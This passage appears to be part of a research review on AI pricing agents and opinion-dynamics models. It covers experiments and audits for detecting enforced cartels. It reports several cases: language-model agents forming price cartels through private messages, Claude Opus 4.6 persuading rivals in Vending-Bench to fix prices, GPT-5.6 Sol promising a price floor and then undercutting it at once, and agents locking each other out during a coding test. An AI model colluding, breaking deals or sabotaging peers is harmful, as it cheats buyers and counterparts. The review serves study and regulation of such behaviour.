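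Fish and colleagues partly answer the second objection. The inserted sentences raised prices by 0.058 with the volume wording, but by only 0.020 with the profit wording. They take this as a sign that sellers with the profit wording were already avoiding price wars, even when they didn't write about them.

Fish and colleagues also tried to make the sellers less patient, which should weaken any threat of retaliation. They rewrote the volume wording to state that sooner profit is always better than later profit. The average price hardly changed (1.685 instead of 1.689), and the sellers became more likely to write about price wars. The researchers speculate that any mention of the future makes the model consider it more. This could be evidence against the idea that the sellers weigh the cost of retaliation, but the researchers didn't specify how strong the preference should be, and a mild preference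 would leave a cartel intact.

When the competitor's price was 0.10 lower, a seller with the profit wording charged about 0.01 less in the next period, and a seller with the volume wording charged about 0.002 less. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with rewards and punishments. The pattern doesn't establish enforcement, because a seller that considers only its current profit would also partly match a price cut.

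### Dividing a market

Firms can also avoid competition by staying out of each other's markets. Lin and colleagues (2024) studied language-model firms that sold several goods and chose how much of each to supply. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), which set out to replicate their experiment, firms with a lasting memory came to specialise in different goods without communicating directly.

Two firms can earn more by dividing markets between them than by competing in each one. Suppose they sell two goods that cost nothing to make, and the price of each good is 12 minus the number of units on sale. If both firms sell both goods, each supplies 4 units of each. The price is then 4, and each firm earns 16 per good, or 32 in total. If each firm sells a different good, it supplies 6 units at a price of 6 and earns 36, while buyers pay 50% more per unit.

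Specialisation can also arise without collusion, however. A firm that makes one good more cheaply than its competitor tends to sell more of it, and a firm that did well with one good early on may continue with it. The division is a cartel only if a firm could gain by entering the other's market but stays out because it expects the other to respond.

### Agents with a chat channel

Messages make a cartel much easier to recognise, because the agents write down what they intend to do. In *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a study posted on an online forum, six language-model agents, three buyers and three sellers, traded for eight rounds. Buyers submitted bids and sellers asking prices without seeing the other offers, and each matched pair traded at the midpoint of its bid and asking price.

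A seller that asks $70 and is matched with a buyer who bids $93 therefore receives $81.50. If it asks $80 and still gets the buyer, it receives $86.50. But another seller could ask less and take the buyer, so all three sellers gain if they agree to keep their asking prices high.

The agents could send private messages or stay silent. The study reports that agents based on all 13 models tested used the messages to form cartels. They agreed on minimum prices, and some took turns at the most profitable trades. One seller, running on xAI's Grok 4, proposed an asking price for each of the three sellers and asked the other two to agree.

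OpenAI's model o3 then scored the agents' logged conduct for illegality on a scale up to 10. The share of games that scored 7 or more ranged from 19 percent for Grok 3 Beta to 75 percent for Grok 4. The share tended to be higher for models that reason at length before answering. It was 71 percent for DeepSeek R1, which does so, compared with 26 percent for DeepSeek V3, which doesn't. All 13 models are now more than a year old.

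These scores probably overstate how often the sellers formed a cartel. In one variant, the researchers blocked messages between agents on the same side of the market, and sellers made deals with buyers instead. A DeepSeek R1 seller told a buyer what to bid, named its own asking price and proposed that they undercut the others. The judge gave this 10 out of 10, although a seller that undercuts other sellers to win a customer is competing with them. In the main games, a Grok 3 Beta seller also scored 9 for agreeing on a price with one buyer. Such deals may subvert a sealed auction, but they are not a sellers' cartel. The scores are also based on what the agents wrote and don't measure how much more the buyers paid.

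Nobody in the study told the agents to communicate or hinted that they should coordinate, but other parts of the set-up pushed them in that direction. The prompt gave the agents one goal, to maximise their cumulative profit, and described each of them as solely an execution algorithm, with risk checks handled elsewhere. An agent could take this to mean that somebody else was responsible for keeping its conduct legal. The chat channel also had few uses other than discussing prices. The study did not test a prompt that orders the agents to obey antitrust law, leaving that for future work.

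Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a simpler market in which three to eight agents bought stock at the same wholesale price of 10 and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent had already written in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niches.

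When Anthropic removed the private channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny, using a public list of offers. Anthropic also calls this collusion. But sellers of identical goods also charge identical prices when competition has pushed them down to cost, so the price level is better evidence of collusion than the match. Anthropic's account doesn't include the price level or the number of runs.

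Anthropic's explanation is that copies of one model think alike, so they tend to make the same choice in similar situations. In another of its tests, 30 agents began work on a computer game at the same time, and 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. Sellers this similar could arrive at the same price without reacting to each other. Similarity can also work against cooperation. Anthropic's agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game with the same incentives as the two-price market, and could send each other messages. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which lowered everyone's reward.

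The same publication describes agents that sabotaged one another in a coding test with no market. Three agents each had orders to rewrite the same program in a different language, and they shut down each other's processes and locked each other out. The conflict came from incompatible instructions, so it is weak evidence of how agents behave in a cartel.

### Proposing a cartel and keeping to it

Andon Labs, a start-up, tests models by having them run a simulated vending machine business for a year. Each model starts with $500, and its score is the money it has at the end. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, pay and trade with each other.

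Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 competed in the Arena against Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. According to a summary on the website Claude World, it persuaded all three to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. An Inc. newsletter quotes an email in which Opus 4.6 told one competitor about its arrangement with GPT-5.2. Futurism reports that the price of water did rise to $3 and that Opus 4.6 congratulated itself on its pricing coordination. Fish and colleagues cite this contest as a reason to expect more collusion in real markets, where agents may be able to communicate, than in their own experiments, where the sellers did not.

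Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, but less than earlier models had. It also earned less. This may not be due to colluding less, since its results also fell in the single-player version, where there are no competitors to collude with.

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 competed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The agents knew that the others were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model was which. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted by the blogger Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

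Suppose that 90 customers a day buy from the cheapest machine and split equally when prices are the same. At $2.15, each seller serves 30 customers and earns $19.50. If Sol drops its price to $2.14, it serves all 90 and earns $57.60. If the others then match its price, each seller earns $19.20, only 30 cents less than under the agreement. That loss would hardly punish Sol, so the others would have to cut prices much further to make undercutting unprofitable.

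Sol's proposal was therefore poor evidence of a cartel. An agent that plans to undercut its competitors benefits if they first promise to keep their prices up, so it can propose a price floor to compete. The forum study's illegality scores have the same weakness, since an agent can get a high score for proposing a price floor and then undercut that floor. Price records are more informative. They show that Opus 4.6's agreement changed what customers paid for water, while Sol abandoned its agreement at once.

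Andon Labs attributes the misconduct it found in earlier models to their pursuit of a high score. The score counts only money, and the agents can make deals by email. The contest therefore rewards a profitable cartel, even though the agents aren't told to form one, and it also rewards profitable betrayal. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. One contest isn't enough to establish whether the broken agreement explains Sol's narrow lead. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) instead puts Opus 5 first with $11,182, but that figure is the model's average from the single-player version.

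## How can an enforced cartel be told from high prices that nobody enforces?

Whether a group of expensive sellers is an enforced cartel depends on how they would respond if one of them cut its price. Price records can't show that response if nobody made a cut, so Tran and Yu test for it by experiment. They copy a running market, force one seller in the copy to cut its price, and check whether the rival's response makes the cut unprofitable.

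### High prices without a strategy

An agent can score high on the price index because it has misjudged what customers will pay. Before any training, Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model from Alibaba, scored 13.1 in the standard two-seller game. It earned 13% of the competitive profit, and its prices did not change when its rival's did.

An agent may also copy a number from its prompt. Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34." to the prompt of the same model, which otherwise charged about 8.60. The model then opened at 1.34 in 51 percent of sessions. Of 19 trained versions, 16 opened at 1.34 in at least 97 percent of sessions. When the line gave 1.70 instead, the one version they tested charged a median of 1.69. That is a price index of 0.48, which an observer could mistake for moderate collusion.

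Agents that follow a fixed rule can also look like a cartel. In the trading market described earlier, Qwen3-0.6B trained against copies of itself and learned to order exactly one unit for each unit of difference between the asset's value and its average. When noise orders vary twice as much as the value does, competitive traders order 1.41 units and a cartel orders 1.06. The agents therefore scored 1.18 on an index where 0 is competition and 1 is a cartel, and they earned as much as a cartel would. A separate run with half as much noise produced the same rule, but the competitive order in that market is 0.71, so the agents scored −1.62, far more aggressive than competition. The agent from the noisier market placed the same orders when it had no rival.

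### Why past prices do not settle it

Fish and colleagues looked for punishment by measuring how closely a seller's price followed its rival's last price. Sellers that ignore the future can also produce this pattern. Tran and Yu confirmed this by rerunning the experiment with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and telling it that future profits did not count. Its price still moved by 0.21 for each unit of change in the rival's last price, twice the figure for GPT-4 with the same wording.

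Sellers can also enforce a high price without producing this correlation. If two sellers charge 2.00 in every period because each would match any cut, their prices never vary, so the correlation cannot be computed.

### The audit, step by step

The procedure adapts the forced price cut of Calvano and colleagues to agents whose answers are partly random:

1. Save a running market, including past prices, the agents' notes and the random draws that will shape their later answers.
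2. Copy it. In the copy, replace one seller's price for one period, either with a price 10 percent lower or with the price that maximises its current profit.
3. Let the original and the copy run for several more periods.
4. Subtract the rival's price in the copy from its price in the original, and divide by the size of the forced cut. A result of 1 means that the rival matched the cut in full, and 0 means that it did not respond.
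5. Compare the discounted profits of the seller that cut its price with its profits in the original.

Suppose both sellers charge 1.81. Under the demand formula given earlier, each earns 0.328 a period. If one cuts its price to 1.63, it earns 0.367 in that period, a gain of 0.039. The table shows what happens if it then returns to 1.81 and the rival responds for one period, with a discount factor of 0.95.

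| Rival's price in the next period | Response per unit of the cut | Profit of the seller that cut, next period | Total gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.81 (no response) | 0 | 0.328 | +0.039 |
| 1.73 (best reply for current profit) | 0.43 | 0.286 | about 0 |
| 1.63 (full match) | 1 | 0.230 | −0.054 |

In the middle row, the rival's response wipes out the gain from cheating even though it isn't a punishment, so checking whether cheating pays is not enough to identify a cartel. Tran and Yu therefore also require the response to be stronger than that of a seller maximising its current profit.

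The test covers price cuts that last one period, so it can miss sellers that punish only longer or deeper cuts. Noise is a smaller problem because it widens the margin of error without favouring either verdict. In copies where nobody cut a price, models that Tran and Yu ran on their own machines gave the same answer as the original in 94 to 98 percent of calls, while OpenAI's hosted models did so in only 23 to 45 percent.

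### Controls

Some of the controls are placebos, agents that cannot be colluding because they trade alone or are instructed or trained to consider only the current period. One placebo showed that concern for the future can't explain what looked like mild punishment by Qwen3-32B, a larger model in the same family. The model cut its price by 0.51 for each unit a rival cut, more than a best reply would, but it still cut by 0.48 when told to maximise only its current profit.

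Another control is to change the currency by multiplying every cost and every customer's willingness to pay by ten. Sellers in equilibrium then charge ten times as much, and their price index stays the same whether they compete or collude. After training against copies of itself in the pricing game, Qwen3-0.6B charged its cost plus 0.50, close to the competitive markup of 0.47, so it seemed to have learned to compete. When the cost rose to 10 and the competitive price to 14.73, it still added 0.50 and charged 10.50, and its index fell from 0.06 to −0.94. A stable index is much weaker evidence than one that changes, because some fixed rules scale with the currency. For example, an agent that always charges twice its cost has an index of 1.17 in both currencies.

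Tran and Yu also ran the audit on agents known to punish. Q-learners in the pricing game responded to a forced price cut by cutting their own price 1.3 times as much, and the forced cut lost money. They also cut their price after a rival raised its own, a puzzle that Epivent and Lambin had pointed out. Qwen3-8B agents told to answer any price cut with one period at the competitive price cut theirs by 1.72 times the forced cut, which also lost money.

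In the trading market, the audit detected punishment only when traders could see each other's orders. Traders told to punish then raised their orders by 0.34 per unit of value after a rival deviated. When they saw only the total of all orders, their response was 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero, because they kept reacting to noise. This weakens a broader result of the study, that only 2 of 140 tests on uninstructed language-model traders found a significant response, about as many as chance would produce. Orders were hidden in 116 of those tests. The other 24 are better evidence because the orders were visible, and none found a significant response. Most of the prompted traders earned no more than the competitive profit, so they had no cartel to enforce.

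### Same profits, different answers to a price cut

The clearest case for the audit comes from Tran and Yu, who trained models on the profits the models earned. Their method, GRPO, runs eight sessions side by side and makes the model more likely to repeat answers that earned more than the group's average. When all eight sessions agree, none earns more than the average, so the model learns nothing from them.

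One set of agents trained against a tit-for-tat rival, which copies the agent's last price. Undercutting it is profitable for only one period, so the agents learned to keep their prices high. Another set trained against a cheater, which charges the monopoly price but cuts it by 10 to 25 percent in about half of all periods. These agents learned to copy the cheater's last price. Copying a reduced price is profitable when the cheater returns to the monopoly price in the next period, because the agent is then the cheaper seller.

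Tran and Yu then paired each agent with a copy of itself. The table shows the first training run of each kind, with profits and gains as multiples of one period's competitive profit.

| Trained against | Price index | Profit | Response to a 10 percent cut | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself | 0.06 | 1.05 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Tit-for-tat rival | 1.17 | 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
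| Cheating rival | 1.16 | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

Agents in the last two rows charged 2.00, twice their cost, in nearly every period and earned almost the same. The agent trained against tit-for-tat had learned to avoid provoking retaliation but did not retaliate itself, so a seller would have gained by undercutting it. The agent trained against the cheater matched the price cut in full, so the cut lost money. When Tran and Yu put one of each in the same market, the audit correctly identified the enforcer.

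The result did not hold in every run. None of the three runs against tit-for-tat produced enforcement. Of the nine runs against the cheater, seven produced pairs that kept prices high, and four of those pairs enforced them, though two did so only narrowly. In the other three, a price cut led the two copies to alternate as the cheaper seller from one period to the next, which left the one that cut first better off. With only nine runs, the true share of enforcing pairs could be anywhere from 14 to 79 percent. Three of nine pairs built on other small models also enforced high prices.

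Enforcement was weak even in the pairs that enforced. At a price of 2.00, a seller that cuts its price by 10 percent gains 0.395 of a competitive profit, then loses 0.434 a period later if the rival matches the cut. If the rival matches only once, the cut loses money only when the discount factor is above 0.91. A 5 percent cut gains about 0.23 and loses about 0.21, so it is profitable even if the rival matches it. A 20 percent cut gains 0.42 and loses 0.85. Copying a rival's price therefore deters large cuts but not small ones, partly because 2.00 is above the monopoly price and a slightly lower price benefits both sellers.

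An agent could punish the cheater more harshly by setting a price at least 0.1 below both the competitive price and the cheater's price, which stopped the cheating for ten periods. This price war would have earned the agent more than matching the cheater's price, but agents in the nine runs tried it only 5 to 23 times per run in roughly 40,000 responses, too rarely to learn it. Q-learners, which try every price, found it in 49 of 50 runs, but they had thirty times as much experience.

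When Tran and Yu forced one in ten of the agents' responses to be a price war, the agents learned to wage one in all four runs with the basic set-up. But in three of those runs, they did so mostly in situations like those where they had practised it, such as early in a session or after a cut from the monopoly price. A model's learned behaviour against one rival is therefore a poor guide to how it will respond to another.

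These models have 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the models firms would probably use, and they trained for a few hundred rounds at most. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might find the price war without help, although untrained models of up to 32 billion parameters tried it no more often.

### What prompted models did, and what they wrote

Most firms would prompt a ready-made model rather than train one. Tran and Yu audited nine such models in the pricing game without telling them to punish price cuts, and only GPT-5.2 did. When a rival cut its price by 10 percent, GPT-5.2 lowered its own price by 1.01 for each unit of the rival's cut, while the best reply would have been to lower it by 0.37. When told to maximise only its current profit, it lowered its price by 0.45 per unit.

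GPT-5.2 reached stable, cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level. Tran and Yu went back to the two cartel-like sessions and forced six price cuts in each. The rival matched every cut, and cutting cost an average of 0.28 of a competitive profit in one session and 0.41 in the other.

Tran and Yu then rebuilt the session that had settled at 1.81, with the same history and written plans, but changed the goal to current profit. The rival now lowered its price by 0.40 for each unit of the cut, close to the best reply of 0.43. The cuts lost about as much money as before, which confirms that the loss alone can't identify a punisher. This is good evidence that GPT-5.2 punishes because it has been told that future profits count. But it comes from four cuts in one session, which Tran and Yu chose after seeing its prices.

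Plans and messages were a poor guide to behaviour. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 percent of its responses. Open models did so in up to 16 percent, but none of them retaliated. In 6 of 40 final plans, gpt-oss-20b wrote a rule to match a rival's lower price, but in the tests it followed cuts no more than a best reply would. GPT-5.2's plan also had a rule to match cuts, which the model obeyed under only one of the two goals.

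In the trading market, Qwen3-8B agents could send each other one short message per period. In periods when the asset's value gave them a reason to trade, about four in five messages proposed acting together. None contained a threat, and no trader responded when the other deviated. A longer negotiation might have produced a real agreement, but the experiment did not test this.

### Whether the cause matters if buyers pay the same

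Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, defend judging agents by their prices. They agree that high prices harm buyers whatever the cause, and add that the cause is hard to observe. Competition authorities can't read executives' minds, and they act on conduct without knowing whether it came from strategy or habit. Because language models are just as opaque, Keppo and colleagues regard measuring outcomes as the only feasible diagnosis at present. In their pricing experiments, they look for prices that stabilize above the competitive level.

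An authority doesn't need to force a price cut if it only wants to know whether buyers are overpaying. But checking for overpayment is not the only feasible test, because a forced cut tests conduct without requiring access to a model's reasoning.

The remedy also depends on why prices are high. By the criteria of Keppo and colleagues, the agents trained against tit-for-tat and those trained against the cheater would count as equally collusive. But if one firm tried a 10 percent price cut in a market of agents trained against tit-for-tat, it would earn more and might keep the lower price. In a market of agents trained against the cheater, the same firm would lose money and have a reason to raise its price again. Encouraging firms to experiment could therefore bring prices down in the first market and fail in the second.

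Tran and Yu accept that the distinction between an enforced cartel and unenforced high prices is less sharp for AI agents than for human cartels. Changing GPT-5.2's stated goal was enough to stop it punishing rivals, whereas an authority can't remove a human executive's wish to punish a rival by editing a sentence.

### Auditing a seller by its regret

Tran and Yu's test needs a market that an auditor can copy, which for an agent already in use would usually mean a simulated replica. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, distrust tests on simulated inputs because no tester can cover every situation an algorithm will meet, and because a firm could hide collusive behaviour from the tester, as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions. They propose auditing the data a seller's algorithm records while it is in use.

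The audit by Hartline and colleagues measures how much more a seller would have earned at other prices if its rivals had still charged what they did. This shortfall is called regret. In the market where both sellers charge 1.81, each earns 0.328 a period. Either seller's best reply to 1.81 is about 1.62, which would earn it 0.368, so each has a regret of 0.04 a period. Some algorithms' average regret shrinks toward zero as data accumulates, whatever their rivals do, so the researchers think it reasonable to require low regret of every pricing algorithm.

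Because the calculation holds rivals' prices fixed, it ignores retaliation. A cartel member that keeps its price high for fear of a price war and an agent that charges too much by mistake both have high regret, so both would fail the audit. Hartline and colleagues find this acceptable because an algorithm that misses obvious profit is a bad algorithm anyway. They cite a 1988 ruling in which Judge Breyer doubted that a court could order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions when setting prices. The regret standard amounts to such an order, but a program can follow it.

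A simple test compares the seller's profit with what it would have earned from the best single price. Hartline and colleagues show how a colluding seller can pass this test. In their example, seller 1 has a cost of 0.1, and buyers value each seller's product at anything from 0 to 1. Seller 2 keeps its price at 0.66. Seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less, and it charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66.

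Seller 1 then earns about 0.178 per buyer. The best single price, about 0.52, would earn 0.177, so the simple test finds nothing wrong. But if seller 1 had charged 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, it would have earned 0.191. Calibrated regret, the measure that Hartline and colleagues use, catches this. It is the largest average gain from any rule that replaces each price the seller used with another:

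calibrated regret = maximum over rules σ of the average of [profit at σ(*p*) − profit at *p*]

Here *p* is the price the seller charged in a given period, and σ(*p*) is the price that the rule puts in its place.

An auditor cannot see how much a seller would have sold at prices it did not charge. The 2024 audit therefore requires the algorithm to try every price occasionally and to record the probability of each. If it charges a price 5 percent of the time, each sale at that price counts twenty times in the estimate. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops the requirement to try every price, because a seller may have an innocent reason to charge 2.99 and never 3.00. Its test assumes the highest regret that the data allow for untried prices, and a seller passes if even this figure is low.

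They also strengthen the case against the best-single-price test with an example in which neither seller has private information. One seller manipulates a common type of learning algorithm into charging high prices a substantial share of the time. Both sellers earn more than they would in equilibrium, and both pass the test.

Unknown costs are a harder problem, because the auditor allows for a range of possible costs and gives the seller the benefit of the doubt. In the market at 1.81, the true cost is 1, but a cost of 1.39 would make 1.81 the competitive price and leave both sellers with no regret. Hartline and colleagues found that Q-learners that had settled on high prices failed the audit when the range of costs was narrow and accurate, but passed when it extended far above their true cost. An authority would then have to investigate what the product could reasonably cost to supply, which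 is the kind of case-by-case inquiry that US antitrust law calls the rule of reason.

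## When do simple rules for updating beliefs produce consensus, camps or extremes?

Agents that only exchange opinions have no profits to guide them, so the group's final opinions depend on how each agent revises its view after hearing from others. Social scientists have modelled this process since the 1950s, and *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reviews the results. Some rules always bring a connected group to consensus, while others split it into camps or leave agents with views more extreme than any held at the start.

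### Averaging

The statistician Morris DeGroot published the standard model in 1974. In each round, every agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of its own opinion and those of the agents it listens to. An agent's weights add up to 1 and never change.

Suppose that A and C listen only to B and themselves, and B listens to everyone.

| Agent | Weights on A, B, C | Starting opinion | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | In the end |
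|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | −0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| C | 0, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.34 |

A's first new opinion is 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.04. After that, A's and C's distances from the final opinion each shrink by 40 percent a round. The final opinion is a weighted average of the starting opinions: 0.3 × (−0.2) + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8. B's starting opinion has the most weight because both A and C listen to B.

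A group always reaches consensus under this rule if every agent can influence every other, directly or through intermediaries, and at least one agent gives some weight to its own opinion. Without the second condition, two agents could swap opinions forever.

The group's average can move along the way, though here it rises only from 0.333 to 0.34. But if A stopped listening to B, A would stay at −0.2 and gradually bring the other two there. A would then be a committed agent, one that influences others but does not change its own position. The average would drift, falling from 0.333 to −0.2 without any new evidence.

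Averaging can't move opinions outside the range they started in, because a weighted average of several numbers can't be higher than the highest of them or lower than the lowest. If every opinion now lies between −0.2 and 0.8, all of them will stay in that range in every later round. If agents end up more extreme than anyone was at the start, something other than averaging must have moved them.

Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, proved that when ties are equally strong in both directions, averaging never increases total disagreement, even if agents listen almost entirely to like-minded others. They defined total disagreement as the sum, over all ties, of the squared difference between the two agents' opinions, weighted by the strength of the tie. In the example above, with each tie given a strength of 1, the total falls from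 0.52 to 0.18 in the first round.

Dandekar and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the measure used. Suppose two committed agents hold −1 and +1, and four other agents start at 0. Two of the four give half their weight to the first committed agent, and two give half to the second. After one round, the four hold −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Each is closer to the committed agent it listens to, so disagreement across ties has fallen, but the standard deviation of all six positions has risen from 0.58 to 0.71. Averaging can therefore split a group, but only toward positions that someone already held.

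Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added an anchor to the model in 1990:

new opinion of agent *i* = λᵢ × (its weighted average under DeGroot's rule) + (1 − λᵢ) × uᵢ

The anchor uᵢ is a fixed opinion, often the one the agent started with, and λᵢ is the agent's openness to influence, from 0 to 1. An agent with λᵢ = 1 follows DeGroot's rule, and one with λᵢ = 0 is a committed agent. If A, B and C each have an openness of 0.5 and are anchored to their starting opinions, their opinions settle at about −0.04, 0.37 and 0.68. The agents still disagree even though they keep influencing each other, and their opinions stay within the starting range.

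### Ignoring distant opinions

Agents may also ignore views that are too far from their own. Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion dynamics and bounded confidence*, studied when discussion leads to consensus and when it divides a group. In their best-known model, an agent's new opinion is the plain average of all opinions, including its own, that differ from its own by no more than a fixed amount, called the confidence bound.

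Five agents start at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9. The table follows them under a narrow and a wide bound.

| Starting opinion | Bound 0.25, after 1 round | Bound 0.65, after 1 round | Bound 0.65, after 2 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.445 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.445 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.445 |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.445 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.445 |

With the narrow bound, two camps form in a single round and then stay fixed, because they are 0.65 apart, too far to hear each other. With the wide bound, the agent at 0.3 hears everyone. It and its neighbours move toward the middle, and by the second round all five agents are close enough to hear each other.

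It also matters when the bound is widened. A bound of 0.6 from the start would also have produced one group from these starting opinions. But if the camps had already formed at 0.20 and 0.85, widening the bound from 0.25 to 0.6 would not reunite them.

In a version from 2000 by Guillaume Deffuant, Gérard Weisbuch and colleagues, agents meet in random pairs. If their opinions differ by less than the bound, both move the same distance toward each other. This leaves the group's average unchanged, so the rule can produce camps but not drift. In a very large population with opinions spread evenly from 0 to 1, consensus requires a bound above 0.5. Under the Hegselmann–Krause rule, a bound of about 0.2 is enough if the number of others each agent hears from grows with the population.

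The speed of updating also affects the outcome. Starnini and colleagues explain that agents that move in small steps stay between the camps for longer and can draw outlying agents toward the centre. If everyone moves quickly, the intermediate opinions disappear and the outlying agents are stranded.

Neither version moves any agent's belief outside the starting range, because agents still only average. Neither version reliably predicts how more complex agents behave, either. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (Nasim and Fay, 2026) found that language-model agents responded differently to the timing of rival campaigns than a matched bounded-confidence population did.

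### Moving past the starting range

Repulsion is one way past the limit. Wander Jager and Frédéric Amblard extended the pairwise model so that agents move apart when their opinions differ by more than a second threshold. For example, if that threshold is 0.6 and two agents at −0.4 and 0.4 each move away by a quarter of the difference between them, they go to −0.6 and 0.6, then to −0.9 and 0.9, and then to the ends of the scale. If agents attract each other below a single threshold and repel each other above it, a group can end in consensus or two camps, but never three.

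Agents can also become more extreme without any hostility, by reading evidence in a biased way. In a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, people with opposing views saw the same inconclusive evidence, and both sides came away with more extreme opinions. Dandekar and colleagues built this into DeGroot's model, with opinions from 0 (the claim is false) to 1 (it is true):

new *x* = (*w x* + *xᵇ s*) / (*w* + *xᵇ s* + (1 − *x*)*ᵇ* (*d* − *s*))

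*x* is the agent's opinion, *w* is the weight it gives to that opinion, *d* is the total weight of its neighbours, and *s* is the part of *d* that supports the claim. The bias *b* determines how strongly the agent favours support for its own side. When *b* is 0, the formula reduces to plain averaging.

If *w* is 0, the rule amounts to raising the agent's old odds to the power *b* and multiplying the result by the odds in the evidence. For example, an agent with a bias of 2 and an opinion of 0.6 starts with odds of 1.5 to 1. If the evidence is evenly balanced, its odds square each round, to 2.25, then 5.1, then 25.6, which brings its opinion to 0.96 after three rounds. An agent that starts at 0.4 and reads the same evidence over the same rounds falls to 0.04.

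Evidence that favours one side doesn't necessarily correct this. If 60 percent of the evidence supports the claim, an agent with a bias of 2 moves toward 1 only if it starts above 0.4. An agent that starts at 0.35 becomes increasingly certain that the claim is false.

Dandekar and colleagues then connected two equally large groups that start on opposite sides, at equal distances from 0.5. Agents in their model give no weight to their own opinion beyond the bias. The outcome depends on the bias and on *h*, which measures how much likelier a tie is within a group than between groups. With *h* = 4, there are three cases:

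- **Bias below 2/(*h* + 1), or 0.4:** everyone converges on 0.5.
- **Bias from 0.4 to just below 1:** the groups disagree permanently but stop short of the extremes. With a bias of 0.5, they settle at about 0.87 and 0.13, even if they started at 0.6 and 0.4.
- **Bias of 1 or more:** one group goes to 1 and the other to 0.

Dandekar and colleagues conclude that a preference for like-minded company doesn't polarise a group unless its members are also biased. This holds when agents average their beliefs, under the measure of disagreement used in the paper, but not when agents exchange arguments.

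Michael Mäs and Andreas Flache gave each agent a set of arguments for and against a claim. The agent's opinion is the average of these arguments, counting each one in favour as +1 and each one against as −1. Agents are more likely to talk to others with similar opinions, and at each meeting an agent adopts one of its partner's arguments. Suppose two agents each hold three arguments for a claim and one against, so both have an opinion of 0.5. If one of them replaces its opposing argument with a supporting one from its partner, its opinion rises to 1, whereas averaging the two agents' opinions would have left both at 0.5.

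The pair can also end up with only opposing arguments. If the agents take turns at random, and both the argument adopted and the argument dropped are random, this happens 25 percent of the time, and the pair ends up with only supporting arguments the other 75 percent. Every pair becomes extreme, but the average over many such pairs stays at 0.5.

In larger groups, a strong enough preference for similar partners can produce two opposed camps. Sven Banisch and Hawal Shamon produced camps without that preference by making agents less likely to accept arguments against their own view. Recommendation algorithms can also polarise readers. Dandekar and colleagues analysed three simple ones. The algorithm that always picked the item most relevant to a reader polarised even unbiased readers. The other two picked a random item the reader already had and then looked for something similar, and they polarised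 only biased readers.

### Confident extremists

A few extremists can move a large group if they influence moderates more than moderates influence them. Deffuant, Amblard and colleagues (2002), in *How can extremism prevail?*, gave every agent an uncertainty as well as an opinion. An agent with opinion *x* and uncertainty *u* has an opinion range from *x* − *u* to *x* + *u*. When agent *i* speaks to agent *j*, agent *j* changes its opinion by

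μ × (overlap / uᵢ − 1) × (xᵢ − xⱼ)

The overlap is the length the two ranges share, and μ sets how fast the listener updates. The listener's uncertainty moves toward the speaker's in the same proportion. If the overlap is no larger than the speaker's uncertainty, the listener doesn't change.

Suppose an extremist with an opinion of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.1 interacts with a moderate with an opinion of 0 and an uncertainty of 1.2. The extremist's range, from 0.8 to 1.0, lies inside the moderate's, so the two ranges overlap by 0.2. With μ at 0.5, the moderate moves halfway, to 0.45, and its uncertainty falls to 0.65. The extremist doesn't move, because the overlap is smaller than the moderate's uncertainty. A moderate with an uncertainty of 0.4 would have ignored the extremist, because their ranges wouldn't overlap.

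The table shows four runs, each with 200 agents and equal numbers of extremists at the two ends.

| Moderates' uncertainty | Extremists in the population | What happened to the moderates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20% | 96% stayed away from the extremes |
| 1.2 | 25% | 43% went to the positive extreme and 56% to the negative |
| 1.4 | 10% | 98% went to the negative extreme |
| 1.4, different random start | 10% | All but one stayed in the centre |

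Deffuant and colleagues had not expected the third outcome, in which almost everyone moved to one end although neither side had more extremists. A mathematical version of the model explains it. A perfectly even start leads to a symmetric result, but when moderates are very uncertain, a slight chance imbalance in the starting opinions can send everyone to one side.

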